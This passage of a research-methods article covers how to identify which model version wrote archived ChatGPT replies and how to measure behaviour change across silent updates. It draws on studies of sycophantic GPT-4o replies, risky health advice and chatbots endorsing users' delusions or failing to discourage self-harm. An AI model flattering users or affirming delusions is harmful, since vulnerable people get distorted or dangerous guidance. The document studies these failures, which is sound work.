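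GPT-5 did the grading for this comparison. The positive behaviours were also ahead in the research assistants' scores for October, but only by about 2.6 to one, so the change of direction is more certain than its size.

The two runs were separate, though Samuel Paech, who created SpiralBench, also co-wrote the later paper. They may have differed in ways that affected the results, such as the settings or the version of Kimi K2 that played the user. GPT-4o's stable results are some evidence against this, because a difference in method should have affected both models. This evidence isn't conclusive, because GPT-4o's scores were so lopsided that a moderate change in method might not have shown.

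The most likely explanation is that OpenAI started serving a new version of GPT-5 under the same name. OpenAI describes "gpt-5-chat-latest" as pointing to the snapshot currently used in ChatGPT, and it updated the default model's handling of distress on 3 October, close to the time of the second run. But researchers see only the text of the replies, so they can't distinguish a new snapshot from an old one with new hidden instructions, a new safety filter or different serving software.

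Kirgis and colleagues conclude that such changes make safety benchmarking "practically for naught". That is too strong, since GPT-4o gave much the same results in both months, but their evidence does show that a benchmark result for such a name needs a date. Repeating the August test on the August version might reveal the cause of the reversal, but researchers cannot use the name to request that version.

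## Ways to recover the version that replied

There are six ways to look for the model version that wrote an old reply. Most of them only narrow the list of candidates.

| Method | What it needs | What it gives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release notes | Time, slug and subscription plan | A list of possible versions | Gradual rollouts and unannounced updates |
| The chatbot's own statement | A chat in which someone asked | Usually a model family or menu name | Models misname themselves |
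| The style of the text | Many replies, plus samples from each candidate | Odds for one version over another | Neighbouring versions write alike |
| Replaying old prompts | The whole conversation and a snapshot that still runs | How typical the old reply is of that snapshot | The right snapshot may not be available |
| A legal request | A provider that the law covers | Records the provider holds and releases | The version may not be among them |
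| Recording during the chat | Preparation | Details that exports omit | No help with old chats |

### Matching dates to release notes

Readers can list the versions that could have written a reply by checking its time and slug against the provider's release notes. For example, an export might contain three replies from GPT-5.2 Instant, dated 15 January, 1 February and 15 February 2026. OpenAI's model release notes have two entries for that model in that period. The company changed the system prompt behind the default personality on 22 January and updated the model's response style on 10 February. The three replies therefore probably come from three configurations. The first two may share a snapshot, since the January entry mentions only a prompt. The February update probably involved new weights, because it also reached the API, where developers write their own instructions.

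The January prompt changed the default personality, but users could choose another style in their settings. The dates don't show whether they did, so a researcher would have to ask the donors.

Gradual rollouts lengthen the list of models that could have replied. When OpenAI added GPT-6.1 Terra to ChatGPT's Work mode in October 2026, it warned that some Plus and Pro users might see Terra at medium effort in the default presets instead of GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort. Two people on the same plan could pick the same preset on the same day and get different models.

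Other dated records can help when the release notes lack detail. Willison (2025) complained that OpenAI had announced the March 2025 update to GPT-4o in a single tweet, but noted that the new version was already second on LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. The leaderboard's name for the version included the date 26 March, one day before OpenAI's announcement.

The version that replied may be missing from a list made from release notes, as with the withdrawn o4-mini snapshot, so any such list should include "an unannounced version" as a possibility.

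### Asking the chatbot what it is

Some archives contain a chat in which the user asked ChatGPT which model it was. The answer may be wrong, because a language model cannot inspect its own weights. The name it gives may come from its instructions or training, or be inferred from the many texts about chatbots it was trained on.

In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested 27 models and found that seven (about 26%) misidentified themselves. The paper also lists cases reported by users, including GPT-4 identifying itself as GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 through the API. Anyone who took such an answer in an archive literally would attribute the reply to the wrong generation of model. Li and colleagues attributed the mistakes to hallucination rather than to one company copying another's model, because the output of these models differed clearly from that of the models they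 claimed to be.

Newer models identify their family more reliably, but not their version. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) asked four reasoning models from that year about their identity through the API. It reports that they gave the right family in 314 trials, with only six cases of confusion or refusal, but never gave their actual model names. The non-reasoning models in the same paper seemed unable to identify themselves reliably. Adversarial questions make self-identification worse. *STEMMA* (2026) used them to push models into false claims about themselves and found that the models mostly claimed to come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

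Asking the model its name may be more reliable in the chat window than through the API, because the provider can put the name in the system prompt. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that ChatGPT would "continue to tell users which model is active when asked". But the help page quoted in Diana's forum thread says ChatGPT's statements about its identity can be mistaken. Even a correct answer would normally be a menu name, which the slug already gives. An answer is most useful when the slug is missing or the answer contradicts it, and then only as a reason to investigate.

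### Inferring the version from the text

If two model versions write differently, it should be possible to tell them apart by their replies. This works well in the laboratory, but an archive of exported chats lacks most of the conditions the method depends on.

#### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way for customers to check whether an API is serving the model it advertises. The customer collects replies from a trusted source and from the API, using the same prompts and settings. A two-sample test then checks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution, meaning the same probabilities for every possible reply.

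The test needs a measure of distance between the two sets. Gao and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar replies are within each set with how similar they are across the sets:

```
MMD = average similarity of two replies from P
    + average similarity of two replies from Q
    - 2 × average similarity of one reply from each
```

The preferred measure of similarity counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token or character. Suppose replies match at 30% of positions on average when they come from the same version, and at 25% when they come from different versions. The MMD is then 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.10. If the versions were identical, all three averages would be about 0.30 and the MMD would be about zero.

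Chance alone can produce a small positive MMD, so the customer can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and recalculate the MMD each time. If the real value is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, the two sources probably differ.

A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. Gao and colleagues measured power on open models they had altered by quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save computing) or by adding a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern). With 25 prompts, an average of 10 replies per prompt from each source, and a 5% false alarm rate, the median power was 77.4%.

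The results for fine-tuning are closer to the case of a silent update. The test detected the change in a small Llama model more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia. Retraining a model for one purpose may therefore detectably change its replies on unrelated topics.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reported less encouraging results. Its tests on smaller quantized models had statistical power below 20%. It also found that copies of the same model could appear very different when different software ran them, so a positive result doesn't always mean the weights differ.

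An archive doesn't contain the data this test needs. It normally holds one reply to each prompt, so there are no pairs of replies to the same prompt to compare for similarity within the archive. Regenerated replies provide a few pairs, but far fewer than ten per prompt. Comparing replies to different prompts wouldn't solve this, since a recipe and a cover letter differ whichever version wrote them. The archive also lacks a reference sample. To find out whether the April 2025 version of GPT-4o wrote a reply, a researcher would need many replies from that version to the same message, but OpenAI withdrew it within days. The test also can show only that two samples came from different sources, without identifying either source.

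*DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based test that needs only one reply per prompt from the unknown source. The test compares that reply with many replies, typically 100, from a reference model on the researcher's own computer, and it needs the probabilities that the reference model gives to each token. It could be used for a history from a chatbot with openly published weights if the researcher could also reconstruct the chatbot's instructions. It can't be used for GPT-4o in ChatGPT, because that model's weights are private.

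#### Telling close versions apart

Another approach is to train a classifier on labelled examples from each candidate and use it to judge new text. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) cites earlier work that picked the right one of five chat systems 97.1% of the time. It also cites LLMmap, which identifies 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy from eight exchanges. But LLMmap relies on answers to specific questions that expose the differences between versions, so it can't be used on a version that is no longer available.

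The owner of an archive knows which service it came from, so the task is to identify the exact model, which is much harder than telling ChatGPT from Claude. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked five leading models who had written each text. The three best judges named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The best judge, Claude Fable 5.2, named the exact model for only 10.7% of all texts.

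Fable 5.2 correctly identified the model behind 64% of texts from the three models released before mid-2025, but only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same company instead, presumably because it had seen more of that model's writing in training. A chatbot asked "which version of GPT wrote this?" is therefore likely to give a confident but outdated answer.

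A classifier trained on replies from the right candidate models does better. For *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) collected replies to 799 prompts and trained classifiers on features such as word choice, grammar and formatting. The classifiers picked the correct model family out of eight 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The closest test to a silent update used two releases of DeepSeek V4 Flash, one dated 31 July. The classifiers told these apart 67–68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

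Modarres and colleagues also created even more closely related models by fine-tuning two small models on maths problems and applying the change at several strengths, from 5% to 100%. Telling each strength from the next one down was close to guesswork for Llama (51–53%) and only slightly easier for Qwen (55–57%). *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) reports the same weakness in a different technique, whose errors were concentrated among models from the same family.

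Accuracy also depends on what the user asked for. In the eight-family test, on prompts it had not trained on, the classifier was right for 95% of replies that gave an argument or advice but only 36% of those that rewrote a supplied passage, since rewriting leaves a model few choices. Short replies also provide less evidence. This method would therefore work poorly on the history of someone who used ChatGPT mainly to polish emails.

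These classifiers recognise a deployed configuration, not necessarily a snapshot. Modarres and colleagues note that text from an API may carry traces of the serving software as well as the model. In a chat window, a classifier could mistake a new system prompt that asked for fewer lists for a new version.

#### How much a weak cue adds

Weak evidence can be useful if there is enough of it, and Bayes' rule gives the amount needed. The odds that one version replied rather than another, after seeing a cue, are the odds before seeing it multiplied by how many times more probable the cue is under the first version than under the second.

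Suppose version A and version B are equally likely to have written a reply, and the reply has a feature 1.2 times as common in B's writing as in A's. The odds for B are then 1.2 to 1, a probability of 1.2 / 2.2, or 54.5%. If 20 independent replies all have the feature, the odds are 1.2²⁰, about 38 to 1, and the probability is 97.5%.

That calculation is too optimistic, because the classifier would almost never assign all 20 of B's replies to B. A classifier whose results each change the odds by a factor of 1.2 in either direction is right only 54.5% of the time. Of 20 replies that B wrote, it would assign about 11 to B and 9 to A. Most of these results cancel out, leaving odds of 1.2², or 1.44 to 1, and a probability of 59%. Reaching 97.5% would typically take about 220 independent replies. Around 16 would be enough with a classifier as good as the one for the two DeepSeek releases, whose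 results each change the odds by a factor of about 2.

Replies in one conversation are not independent, because they share a topic and a user, and earlier replies influence later ones. If all 20 replies have the feature but come from four conversations, and each conversation in effect counts as only one piece of evidence, the odds are 1.2⁴, or about 2 to 1, and the probability is 67% instead of 97.5%. The calculation also assumes that one version wrote all the replies, which may not be true during a rollout.

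The starting odds often matter more than the style. If the release notes make version A nine times as likely as B, one reply with the feature raises B's probability only from 10% to just under 12%. Text is therefore most useful when the dates make both versions about equally likely, such as for a reply sent in the middle of a rollout.

#### The circularity problem

Flattery is the most obvious sign that a reply came from the April 2025 version of GPT-4o. But a study that uses flattery to identify that version's replies can't then report that the version was flattering, because it selected the replies for that trait.

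Suppose an archive has 100 replies from the hours of the rollout, 30 of them flattering. The March version wrote all 100, but the researcher doesn't know this and assigns the 30 flattering replies to the April version and the other 70 to the March version. The table then shows a flattery rate of 100% for the April version and 0% for the March version.

A classifier that identifies the model version from word choice may learn to rely on praise such as "brilliant" and "great question" without anyone telling it to or noticing. Removing these phrases only partly prevents this, because flattering replies may also be longer and contain more exclamation marks and emojis.

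Cues unrelated to the outcome being studied are safer. For example, OpenAI's January 2025 update extended GPT-4o's knowledge into 2024. A reply that correctly describes an event from spring 2024, without a web search or a hint from the user, probably came from the newer version, and knowledge of the event has little to do with the reply's tone. Such cues are rare, and they can only point to the newer version, since a reply that doesn't mention recent events could come from either.

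A researcher can test other cues on replies whose version is already known from their dates. If replies with more bullet points are also more flattering within a single version, using bullet points to assign doubtful replies to versions will also partly sort them by flattery.

### Replaying old prompts

Another approach is to send an old message to a dated snapshot in the API and compare the new reply with the archived one. A single replay is weak evidence, but many replays allow a statistical test. Suppose a snapshot generates 99 new replies to a message. If it also generated the archived reply under the same conditions, that reply has a 1% chance of being the least typical of the 100. If the archived replies are consistently outliers across many prompts, either the snapshot is wrong or the conditions were different.

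The conditions of a replay nearly always differ from those of the original chat. A replay can include the earlier messages from the archive, but not ChatGPT's hidden system prompt or the exact memories the model received. Kirgis and colleagues found gaps between chat and API, as did Klem and Peters, so an archived reply could look untypical even of the snapshot that produced it.

The right snapshot may not be available either. OpenAI released the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to developers as "chatgpt-4o-latest" and said only that it planned to bring the improvements to a dated model in the following weeks. That could mean releasing the same weights under a permanent name or applying similar training to another model. The Decoder reported that "chatgpt-4o-latest" still followed the newest ChatGPT model during the April update. Anyone who wanted to study the April version later therefore had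 to save its replies while it was running.

Some older snapshots remain available in the API after the model is removed from ChatGPT. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it made no changes to the API "at this time". The API snapshot dated 20 November 2024 matches the date of a ChatGPT update, so it is a plausible stand-in for that version, though the weights may not have been identical. Even if they differed, replaying messages on the snapshot can show how that snapshot behaves, such as whether it tends to agree with a certain kind of message.

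### Asking the provider

The provider is the only party whose logs might show which version replied. Donors in the study by Karnam and colleagues followed instructions based on the European right of access and received the text of each conversation, along with metadata that the paper lists as "conversation ID, message ID, creation time, model used, and content type". The list includes no snapshot, system prompt or routing decision.

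This was probably the standard export, not the result of a special search. Of the 300 donors, 149 lived in the United States, and they supplied the same kinds of files as the Europeans. The study therefore shows what people get when they ask for their data in general, but not how OpenAI would respond to someone who asked which model version wrote particular messages.

A narrower request might list a few message IDs and ask for the snapshot, system prompt version and any routing record attached to each. The user could argue that a log entry tied to their own message is personal data. The company could reply that a version number describes its software, not the person, that the details are trade secrets, or that it no longer has the logs. Lawyers and regulators would have to settle the first two objections. The third would end the inquiry, so it is better to ask soon after the conversation.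 Publishing the request and the response, even a refusal, would help other researchers.

### Recording more as conversations happen

For future conversations, researchers don't have to depend on the export. A browser extension can save information as it reaches the user's device, as Lex's capture of "gpt-5-chat-safety" showed. ShareGPT also collected its conversations with an extension. A useful record would include:

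- the live slug and any routing fields,
- the model and reasoning effort the user selected,
- any "Used GPT-5" or similar note under the reply,
- the subscription plan, the app and the time in UTC,
- the settings for memory, personality and web search.

Researchers can also build their own chatbot. WildChat's service sent its users' messages to OpenAI's models through the API, and such a service can request a dated snapshot and store its name and the full system prompt with every reply. This gives the best record of the version, but it covers the researchers' chatbot, not ChatGPT. Another drawback is that users know others will read their messages. Karnam and colleagues found that even among WildChat's most active users, conversations averaged 2.6 exchanges, compared with 6 in the donated ChatGPT histories. Browser capture has the same drawback if participants know about it, as they should.

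Capture from ChatGPT still depends on what OpenAI sends to the browser, and the fields Lex described name a model but not a dated snapshot. A research team can partly make up for this by collecting its own reference samples. Every week it could send the same 25 prompts to ChatGPT, ten times each, in temporary chats with fixed settings. Gao and colleagues used about as many replies, and they suggest using their test this way, with an earlier sample from a service as the reference for a later one. If the test found a difference between two weeks, the team would know that something in the configuration had changed, even if OpenAI announced nothing, but not whether the cause was the weights or the prompt. Donors in another rollout group might also have had the old version for longer. Still, the team would have a date to check against the archives, and saved replies from a version that might soon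 disappear.

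## What the labels can support when behaviour changes

Nobody kept weekly reference samples of ChatGPT's replies for the archives that people have already donated, so researchers who want to know whether its behaviour changed have to rely mostly on the model slug and the date. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* is the fullest example of this approach. Shreyasi Roy Chowdhury and Kiran Garimella collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found 15,555 about health. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to score the safety of the health replies from 1 (least safe) to 7, and counted a conversation as high-risk if its lowest-scoring reply got 3 or less.

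### Health advice from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1

To compare models, the researchers kept the 14,420 health conversations in which a single major model had written the replies. The share rated high-risk rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries.

| Country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10.9% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Brazil | 6.2% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
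| Nigeria | 4.6% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
| Pakistan | 22.2% | 37.1% | 23.7% |

Most of the rise came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. GPT-4o and GPT-5 had nearly the same rates everywhere.

The models' results could differ because different people were asking different things. However, the order of the models stayed the same when the researchers allowed for the country and the kind of health question. The study also looked at the 240 people who had asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 about health. Gemini rated 19.0% of their chats with GPT-5 as high-risk, compared with 27.8% of those with GPT-5.1.

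A change in the questions alone is unlikely to explain that gap. Depending on the country, 40–48% of conversations about managing a medical condition were high-risk, compared with 8–12% of requests for general health information. For the questions alone to raise the rate by 8.8 points, about a quarter of these people's conversations would have had to move from general information to managing a condition, which is a large shift for the same people in about half a year.

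The researchers conclude only that "risk did not decline as ChatGPT was upgraded". They write that they cannot fully separate the effect of the model from the effect of when people used it, and they don't claim that any release is unsafe by design.

This claim is about what people got from ChatGPT, so most doubts about the labels don't affect it. If several models had written the "GPT-5.1" replies, the people who received them would still have got riskier advice than the people who received the "GPT-3.5" ones. But the claim depends on where the series ends. GPT-5.2's rate was lower than GPT-5.1's in every country, by 5 points in Brazil and 20 in Nigeria. There were only 30 to 282 GPT-5.2 conversations per country, partly because the histories from Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan end in December 2025, as *How People Use ChatGPT* reports for the same donors. In a group of 30, one conversation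 moves the rate by more than three points, so the fall may be partly chance. It is too early to conclude either that newer models are becoming less risky or that they keep getting riskier.

### Other explanations for the rise

The study's appendix describes the label as the "model version" that served the conversation, but the GPT-4o group pools at least six versions. A large change in one of them could barely affect the group's average. GPT-4o was the standard model for about 450 days. If the April 2025 version had doubled the high-risk rate from 20% to 40% for four of those days, the average would have risen by less than 0.2 percentage points.

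The GPT-5 label has the same problem. OpenAI changed that model's personality in August 2025 and its handling of distress in October, so the 19.0% for the 240 users may be an average of a lower rate and a higher one. If the rate had already risen by late October, the change would seem to come from GPT-5.1 even though it began under the GPT-5 label. Splitting the GPT-5 conversations at 3 October would be an easy check.

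#### Longer conversations

Scoring a conversation by its worst reply makes long conversations look riskier, because each extra reply is another chance of a low score. If every reply has the same chance p of a high-risk rating, and the ratings are independent, then for a conversation with n replies:

```
chance that the conversation is high-risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
```

If p is 5%, a conversation with two replies has a 10% chance of being high-risk, and one with seven replies has a 30% chance. These chances are close to India's figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1, yet the replies would be equally safe.

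There is no evidence that health conversations grew that much. Ratings within a conversation are also probably related, which weakens the effect. But conversations probably did get longer. Karnam and colleagues found that conversations in which ChatGPT suggested a next step got longer after GPT-4o's release, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella themselves mention longer conversations as a possible reason for the rise.

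Longer conversations may also make individual replies worse. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed real conversations in which users had become delusional. Adding 350 more of the earlier messages before a conversation raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. Few health conversations are close to that long, so this matters more for studies of companionship.

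Whether to correct for conversation length depends on the question. A test of whether GPT-5.1 gives riskier replies should compare single replies, or conversations of equal length. But if the question is whether people face more risk when they use GPT-5.1, the comparison should not correct for length, because a model that keeps offering to continue helps make conversations longer.

#### The conversations left out

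The comparison omits 1,135 conversations (7.3%), mainly because more than one model replied. These conversations are unlikely to be typical. A long chat is more likely to reach a usage limit or continue past a model's retirement, and a sensitive one is more likely to trigger safety routing. If the slug records the model that replied, a GPT-4o chat with one rerouted message drops out of the GPT-4o group, so the group loses some of its most sensitive conversations.

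This selection also complicates the study's result for small models. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate in every country, between 30.1% and 40.6%, against 19.0–24.3% for GPT-5. (The result does show that the exports name the mini model on some replies.) If the study counts GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini as two models, it excludes any chat that began on GPT-5 and moved to the mini model at the usage limit. The remaining mini chats would mostly be ones that people started after using up their allowance. The researchers acknowledge that people who end up on a mini model are self-selected.

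Scoring each reply under its own label would keep the mixed conversations in the analysis. They are useful because the same person discusses the same problem with two models, although the second model's input includes the first model's replies.

#### The date and the judge

Newer models replied on later dates, and much else changed over those three years. For example, people brought more personal matters to ChatGPT, which also retained more information about them.

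The pattern of the rise is some evidence against a steady increase in risk over time. If risk had risen month by month, GPT-5 should have had a clearly higher rate than GPT-4o, the model most of its users had before, but the two rates were almost equal. A better test would follow conversations labelled GPT-4o from mid-2024 to mid-2025. If their rate stayed flat, time alone would be a poor explanation for the jump at GPT-5.1. A rise under the same label would suggest silent updates or changes in what people asked.

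Using one judge, Gemini, for all the models was a good choice, because a human panel working over several years might have become stricter. But the researchers checked only for false alarms. One of them read the 128 high-risk conversations in a sample and found a concrete failure in each. They argue that any risky replies the judge missed would make their estimates conservative. That is true of the overall rate but not of a comparison between models. If Gemini misses more problems in short, plain answers than in long, detailed ones, and older models gave shorter answers, part of the rise comes from the judge. Reading some of the low-risk conversations from each model, with the label hidden, would show whether this happened.

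### How other donation studies use the label

Karnam and colleagues use the label in one comparison, between the topics people discussed under GPT-3.5 and under GPT-4o. The label works there as a rough marker of period, and they use it that way. They conclude that people had brought more sensitive topics to ChatGPT, but not that GPT-4o had caused this.

For most other changes they use the release date of GPT-4o, May 2024, as the dividing line. The share of conversations in which a person followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% before that date to almost 50% after it. The date only loosely indicates which model replied, since 70% of the donors used the free version and may not have had GPT-4o for every message. The measure has the same weakness as scoring by the worst reply, because one accepted suggestion is enough to count the whole conversation. The share would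 therefore rise as conversations got longer, even if people accepted suggestions no more readily than before.

Karnam and colleagues have stronger evidence for a change in how often ChatGPT presents itself as human, for example by writing "I am glad". The share of its messages that did this rose from 30% in mid-2024 to around 60%, while users' tendency to treat it as human stayed between 20% and 30%. They conclude that the model's outputs had changed but users' behaviour had not.

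Their other results support this. They counted single messages, so length matters less, and the habit was about equally common across topics. It was more common when people used ChatGPT as a companion, but companionship grew only from 5.7% to 9.1% of the average person's exchanges. Even if every extra exchange contained such language, they would account for only 3.4 points of a rise of about 30. There is good evidence that ChatGPT wrote differently, but it doesn't show which update was responsible, and most of the rise seems to have come while the main label was still "gpt-4o".

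Fang, Karny and colleagues (2026) avoid the question in *AI-Wrapped*. They gave 82 American adults a playful summary of their year with ChatGPT or Claude, based on 48,495 conversations from 2025. They analysed only the users' messages and summarised each person's whole year at once, which they note limits what they can say about change over time. To protect privacy, they kept only the results, so nobody can later sort the conversations by model.

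The label that causes trouble in their study is "GPT-5-chat-latest", the model they used to write the summaries. OpenAI can point that name at a new version, and participants used the service between 23 December 2025 and 1 February 2026. If the version changed in those six weeks, early and late participants got their summaries from different models. A study that uses a model to measure people should choose a dated snapshot.

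*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* makes the most cautious claims about models. The team analysed the histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. GPT-4o accounted for 81.0% of the chats and GPT-5 for 11.8%, but the team could not identify the model for nine people and says it has too little data to compare GPT-4o with GPT-5.

That caution is justified, because the 81.0% figure doesn't by itself show that GPT-4o caused harm. The team recruited participants from September 2025 to January 2026, and GPT-4o had been the standard model for more than a year before that. Most people with a long history would have had most of their chats with it, whether or not it harmed them. Blaming GPT-4o would require knowing its share of similar people's chats in the same months.

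### When some labels are wrong

Suppose a researcher compares replies labelled A with replies labelled B, and some of the labels are wrong. Let a be the share of "A" replies that B really wrote, and b the share of "B" replies that A really wrote. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the content of the messages, then:

```
observed rate for A = (1 − a) × true rate of A + a × true rate of B
observed rate for B = (1 − b) × true rate of B + b × true rate of A

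observed difference = (1 − a − b) × true difference
```

Suppose A flatters people in 30% of its replies and B in 10%, with a = 0.15 and b = 0.05. The observed rate is 0.85 × 30 + 0.15 × 10 = 27% for replies labelled A and 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 30 = 11% for replies labelled B. The observed difference is therefore 16 points, although the true difference is 20.

Mistakes of this kind make real differences look smaller, and they don't create differences where there are none. They therefore can't explain the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 among the 240 users. They are a bigger worry for a study that finds no difference, since the labels may have blurred a real one. (If more than half the labels in both groups were wrong, the difference would reverse, but that would take a very strange archive.)

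A researcher who knows a and b can undo the shrinkage by dividing both the observed difference and its margin of error by (1 − a − b), so an observed 16 ± 4 becomes 20 ± 5. This improves the estimate of the difference's size but does not make it more certain that the difference exists.

The formula also works for two versions behind one slug if the date of a reply serves as its label. During a gradual rollout, some replies dated after the launch still come from the old version. If they make up a quarter of the "after" group, and the "before" group contains only old-version replies, a 20-point difference between the versions will look like 15 points.

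This reasoning fails when labelling mistakes depend on content, as they would if the slug kept the requested model's name on rerouted messages. For example, two models, A and B, might each answer 200 emotional messages, with flattery in half the replies, and 800 others, with flattery in a tenth. Both would have a true flattery rate of 18%. If 100 of B's replies to emotional messages were labelled as A's, A's measured rate would rise to 230 in 1,100, or 20.9%, and B's would fall to 130 in 900, or 14.4%. The mislabelling alone would create a gap of 6.5 points.

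Researchers can't correct for wrong labels with a formula unless they know which kinds of messages have them. It is safer to leave out periods and topics where routing was likely.

### Separating the model from the date

#### Looking for a break in the trend

Comparing averages before and after an update is misleading if the behaviour was already changing. Suppose flattery rises by one point a month for a year with no update. The average for the last six months will be six points higher than for the first six. Someone who assumed an update had happened at the midpoint would wrongly attribute this difference to it.

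An interrupted time series allows for this. It fits a line to the months before the update and estimates how the series departs from it afterwards:

```
outcome = starting level
        + trend × months since the start
        + jump (only after the update)
        + change in trend × months since the update
```

In the steady example, the jump and the change in trend are both zero. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) uses this method on daily posts in r/MyBoyfriendisAI, a Reddit community for people with AI partners, with the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 as the break. The outcomes are the sentiment of the posts and the share devoted to each topic, so they measure the community's reaction rather than GPT-5's writing. The same method would work on archived replies, with the share of flattering replies as the outcome.

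The method needs an update date from outside the data, because a researcher who tries every week and keeps the one with the biggest jump will nearly always find an apparent effect. The analysis should exclude the days of a gradual rollout and allow for weekends and holidays. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), which covers the histories of 36 American undergraduates, shows that their use dropped during spring break, over the summer and around Christmas. An update in early June would therefore coincide with the end of their coursework.

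A break in the trend also can't separate the effects of two changes made at the same time, such as the end of the April 2025 rollback and the replacement of GPT-4 with GPT-4o.

#### People who kept the old model

A comparison group helps with that problem. The launch of GPT-6 in October 2026 created one, because people who had chosen GPT-5.6 Sol kept it while others moved to GPT-6. Both groups experienced the same news and the same changes to the app during the same weeks.

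Suppose flattery falls from 20% to 12% among people who moved to GPT-6, and from 18% to 15% among people who kept their model. The first group's rate fell by 8 points, but 3 of those points probably had another cause, since the second group's rate also fell by 3. That leaves 5 points to attribute to the move. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

People who deliberately keep an old model differ from those who don't, but that difference alone doesn't invalidate a comparison between them. The comparison fails if the two groups' behaviour was already changing differently, which a researcher can check in the months before the model change. It also fails if the old model was silently updated or if safety routing sent some of its users' messages to another model. Because of safety routing, people who stayed with GPT-4o in autumn 2025 make a poor comparison group.

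OpenAI's A/B tests would provide the ideal comparison, but an archive has no field that shows who was in them.

#### Following the same people

Comparing each person with themselves removes the effect of new users, which can be large. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Conversations across all users became more complex and more concerned with research and writing, but the changes within individual users were only about a third as large. Most of the shift came from newcomers, who used Copilot differently from the start.

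If ChatGPT's replies seem to change over six months, the first thing to check is whether the same people are in the data at the start and the end. A result based on the same people, like the one from the 240 users in the health study, is much harder to dismiss.

People do change over longer periods. *How People Use ChatGPT* covers three years and finds that conversations in which people express themselves became more common within individual users as well as overall. Following the same people therefore works best over a few months around an update.

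Heavy users can also dominate the result. Half of the donors in that corpus had 60 conversations or fewer, but the average was 162. Calculating each person's change first and then averaging the changes is better, because it keeps someone with 2,000 chats from outweighing everyone else. But people with only one or two conversations on each side will add a lot of noise, so it is worth doing the calculation both ways.

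#### Sending the same messages again

The requests can vary in all of these designs. Repeating a fixed set of messages reduces that variation, which is how Kirgis and colleagues found GPT-5's reversal between August and October 2025.

However, only their opening messages were fixed. The simulated user's later messages depended on the replies, so two conversations with the same opening could soon be about different things. A small difference in the first reply might grow over 20 turns.

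Moore and colleagues give every model exactly the same text. They cut off a real transcript after one of the user's messages and ask the tested model for the next reply. For the following test, they cut off the original transcript at a later point, so the tested model's own replies never become part of the conversation. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, because each model has to continue a conversation that another one started.

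They also reran the conversations on a dated GPT-4o snapshot from the API. Delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, appeared in 86.2% of the replies in the original transcripts and 50.3% of the new ones. This drop does not by itself show that GPT-4o had improved, or that the API version was safer than the one in ChatGPT.

Moore and colleagues expected the drop because they had chosen these conversations for their harmful replies. A model's replies vary between tries, so a search for the worst ones will collect many that were bad partly by chance, and a second try will usually be milder even from the same model. About 26% of the original excerpts also had no known model, and some came from GPT-5, so the comparison was not only between GPT-4o and itself.

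Someone who saves the most alarming reply in their archive and resends the message that prompted it should expect the same thing. A fair test chooses messages without looking at the replies, for instance every tenth one.

### How little fits into four days

Even a well-designed study needs enough conversations with the version it is studying. The flattering version of GPT-4o was in use for about four days in April 2025, so the health study's corpus may contain too few conversations with it to show whether it gave riskier health advice.

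The corpus covers about 1,190 days, which works out at some 170 conversations a day. Around 13 of those are about health, so four average days hold about 52 health conversations. Suppose the high-risk rate rose from 20% to 30%, which would be a serious deterioration. The standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) for 52 conversations at a rate of 20% is:

```
√(0.20 × 0.80 / 52) = 0.055, or 5.5 points
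```

The 10-point rise is then 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of about two, and this assumes the normal rate of 20% is known exactly. If the researcher compares the four days with another four, both rates vary by chance and the rise is only 1.2 standard errors. Keeping only the 41 hours in which everyone almost certainly had the new version leaves about 22 health conversations.

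With 52 conversations, and again with the normal rate known, the rate would have to rise to about 37% for an 80% chance of detecting the change. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% between two periods of equal length, each period would need about 290 conversations, or 22 days of the corpus.

April 2025 may have had more conversations per day than the corpus average, because ChatGPT was growing quickly and the early months probably lower that average. But even with twice as many conversations, the difference between two four-day periods would be only 1.7 standard errors. All these figures are also a little optimistic, because several conversations from the same person provide less information than the same number from different people.

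Monthly averages would largely hide the update. *How People Use ChatGPT* tracks its trends by month, which suits changes that take years, but a 10-point rise that lasts four days would add only 1.3 points to April's average.

Changes are easier to detect in behaviour that can appear in any conversation. Flattery isn't limited to medical questions, so a study of it could use all 680 or so conversations from the four days. A rise from 20% to 30% between two such periods would be 4.3 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. The researcher would still have to account for the weekend in the middle of those days and the uncertain hours at either end.

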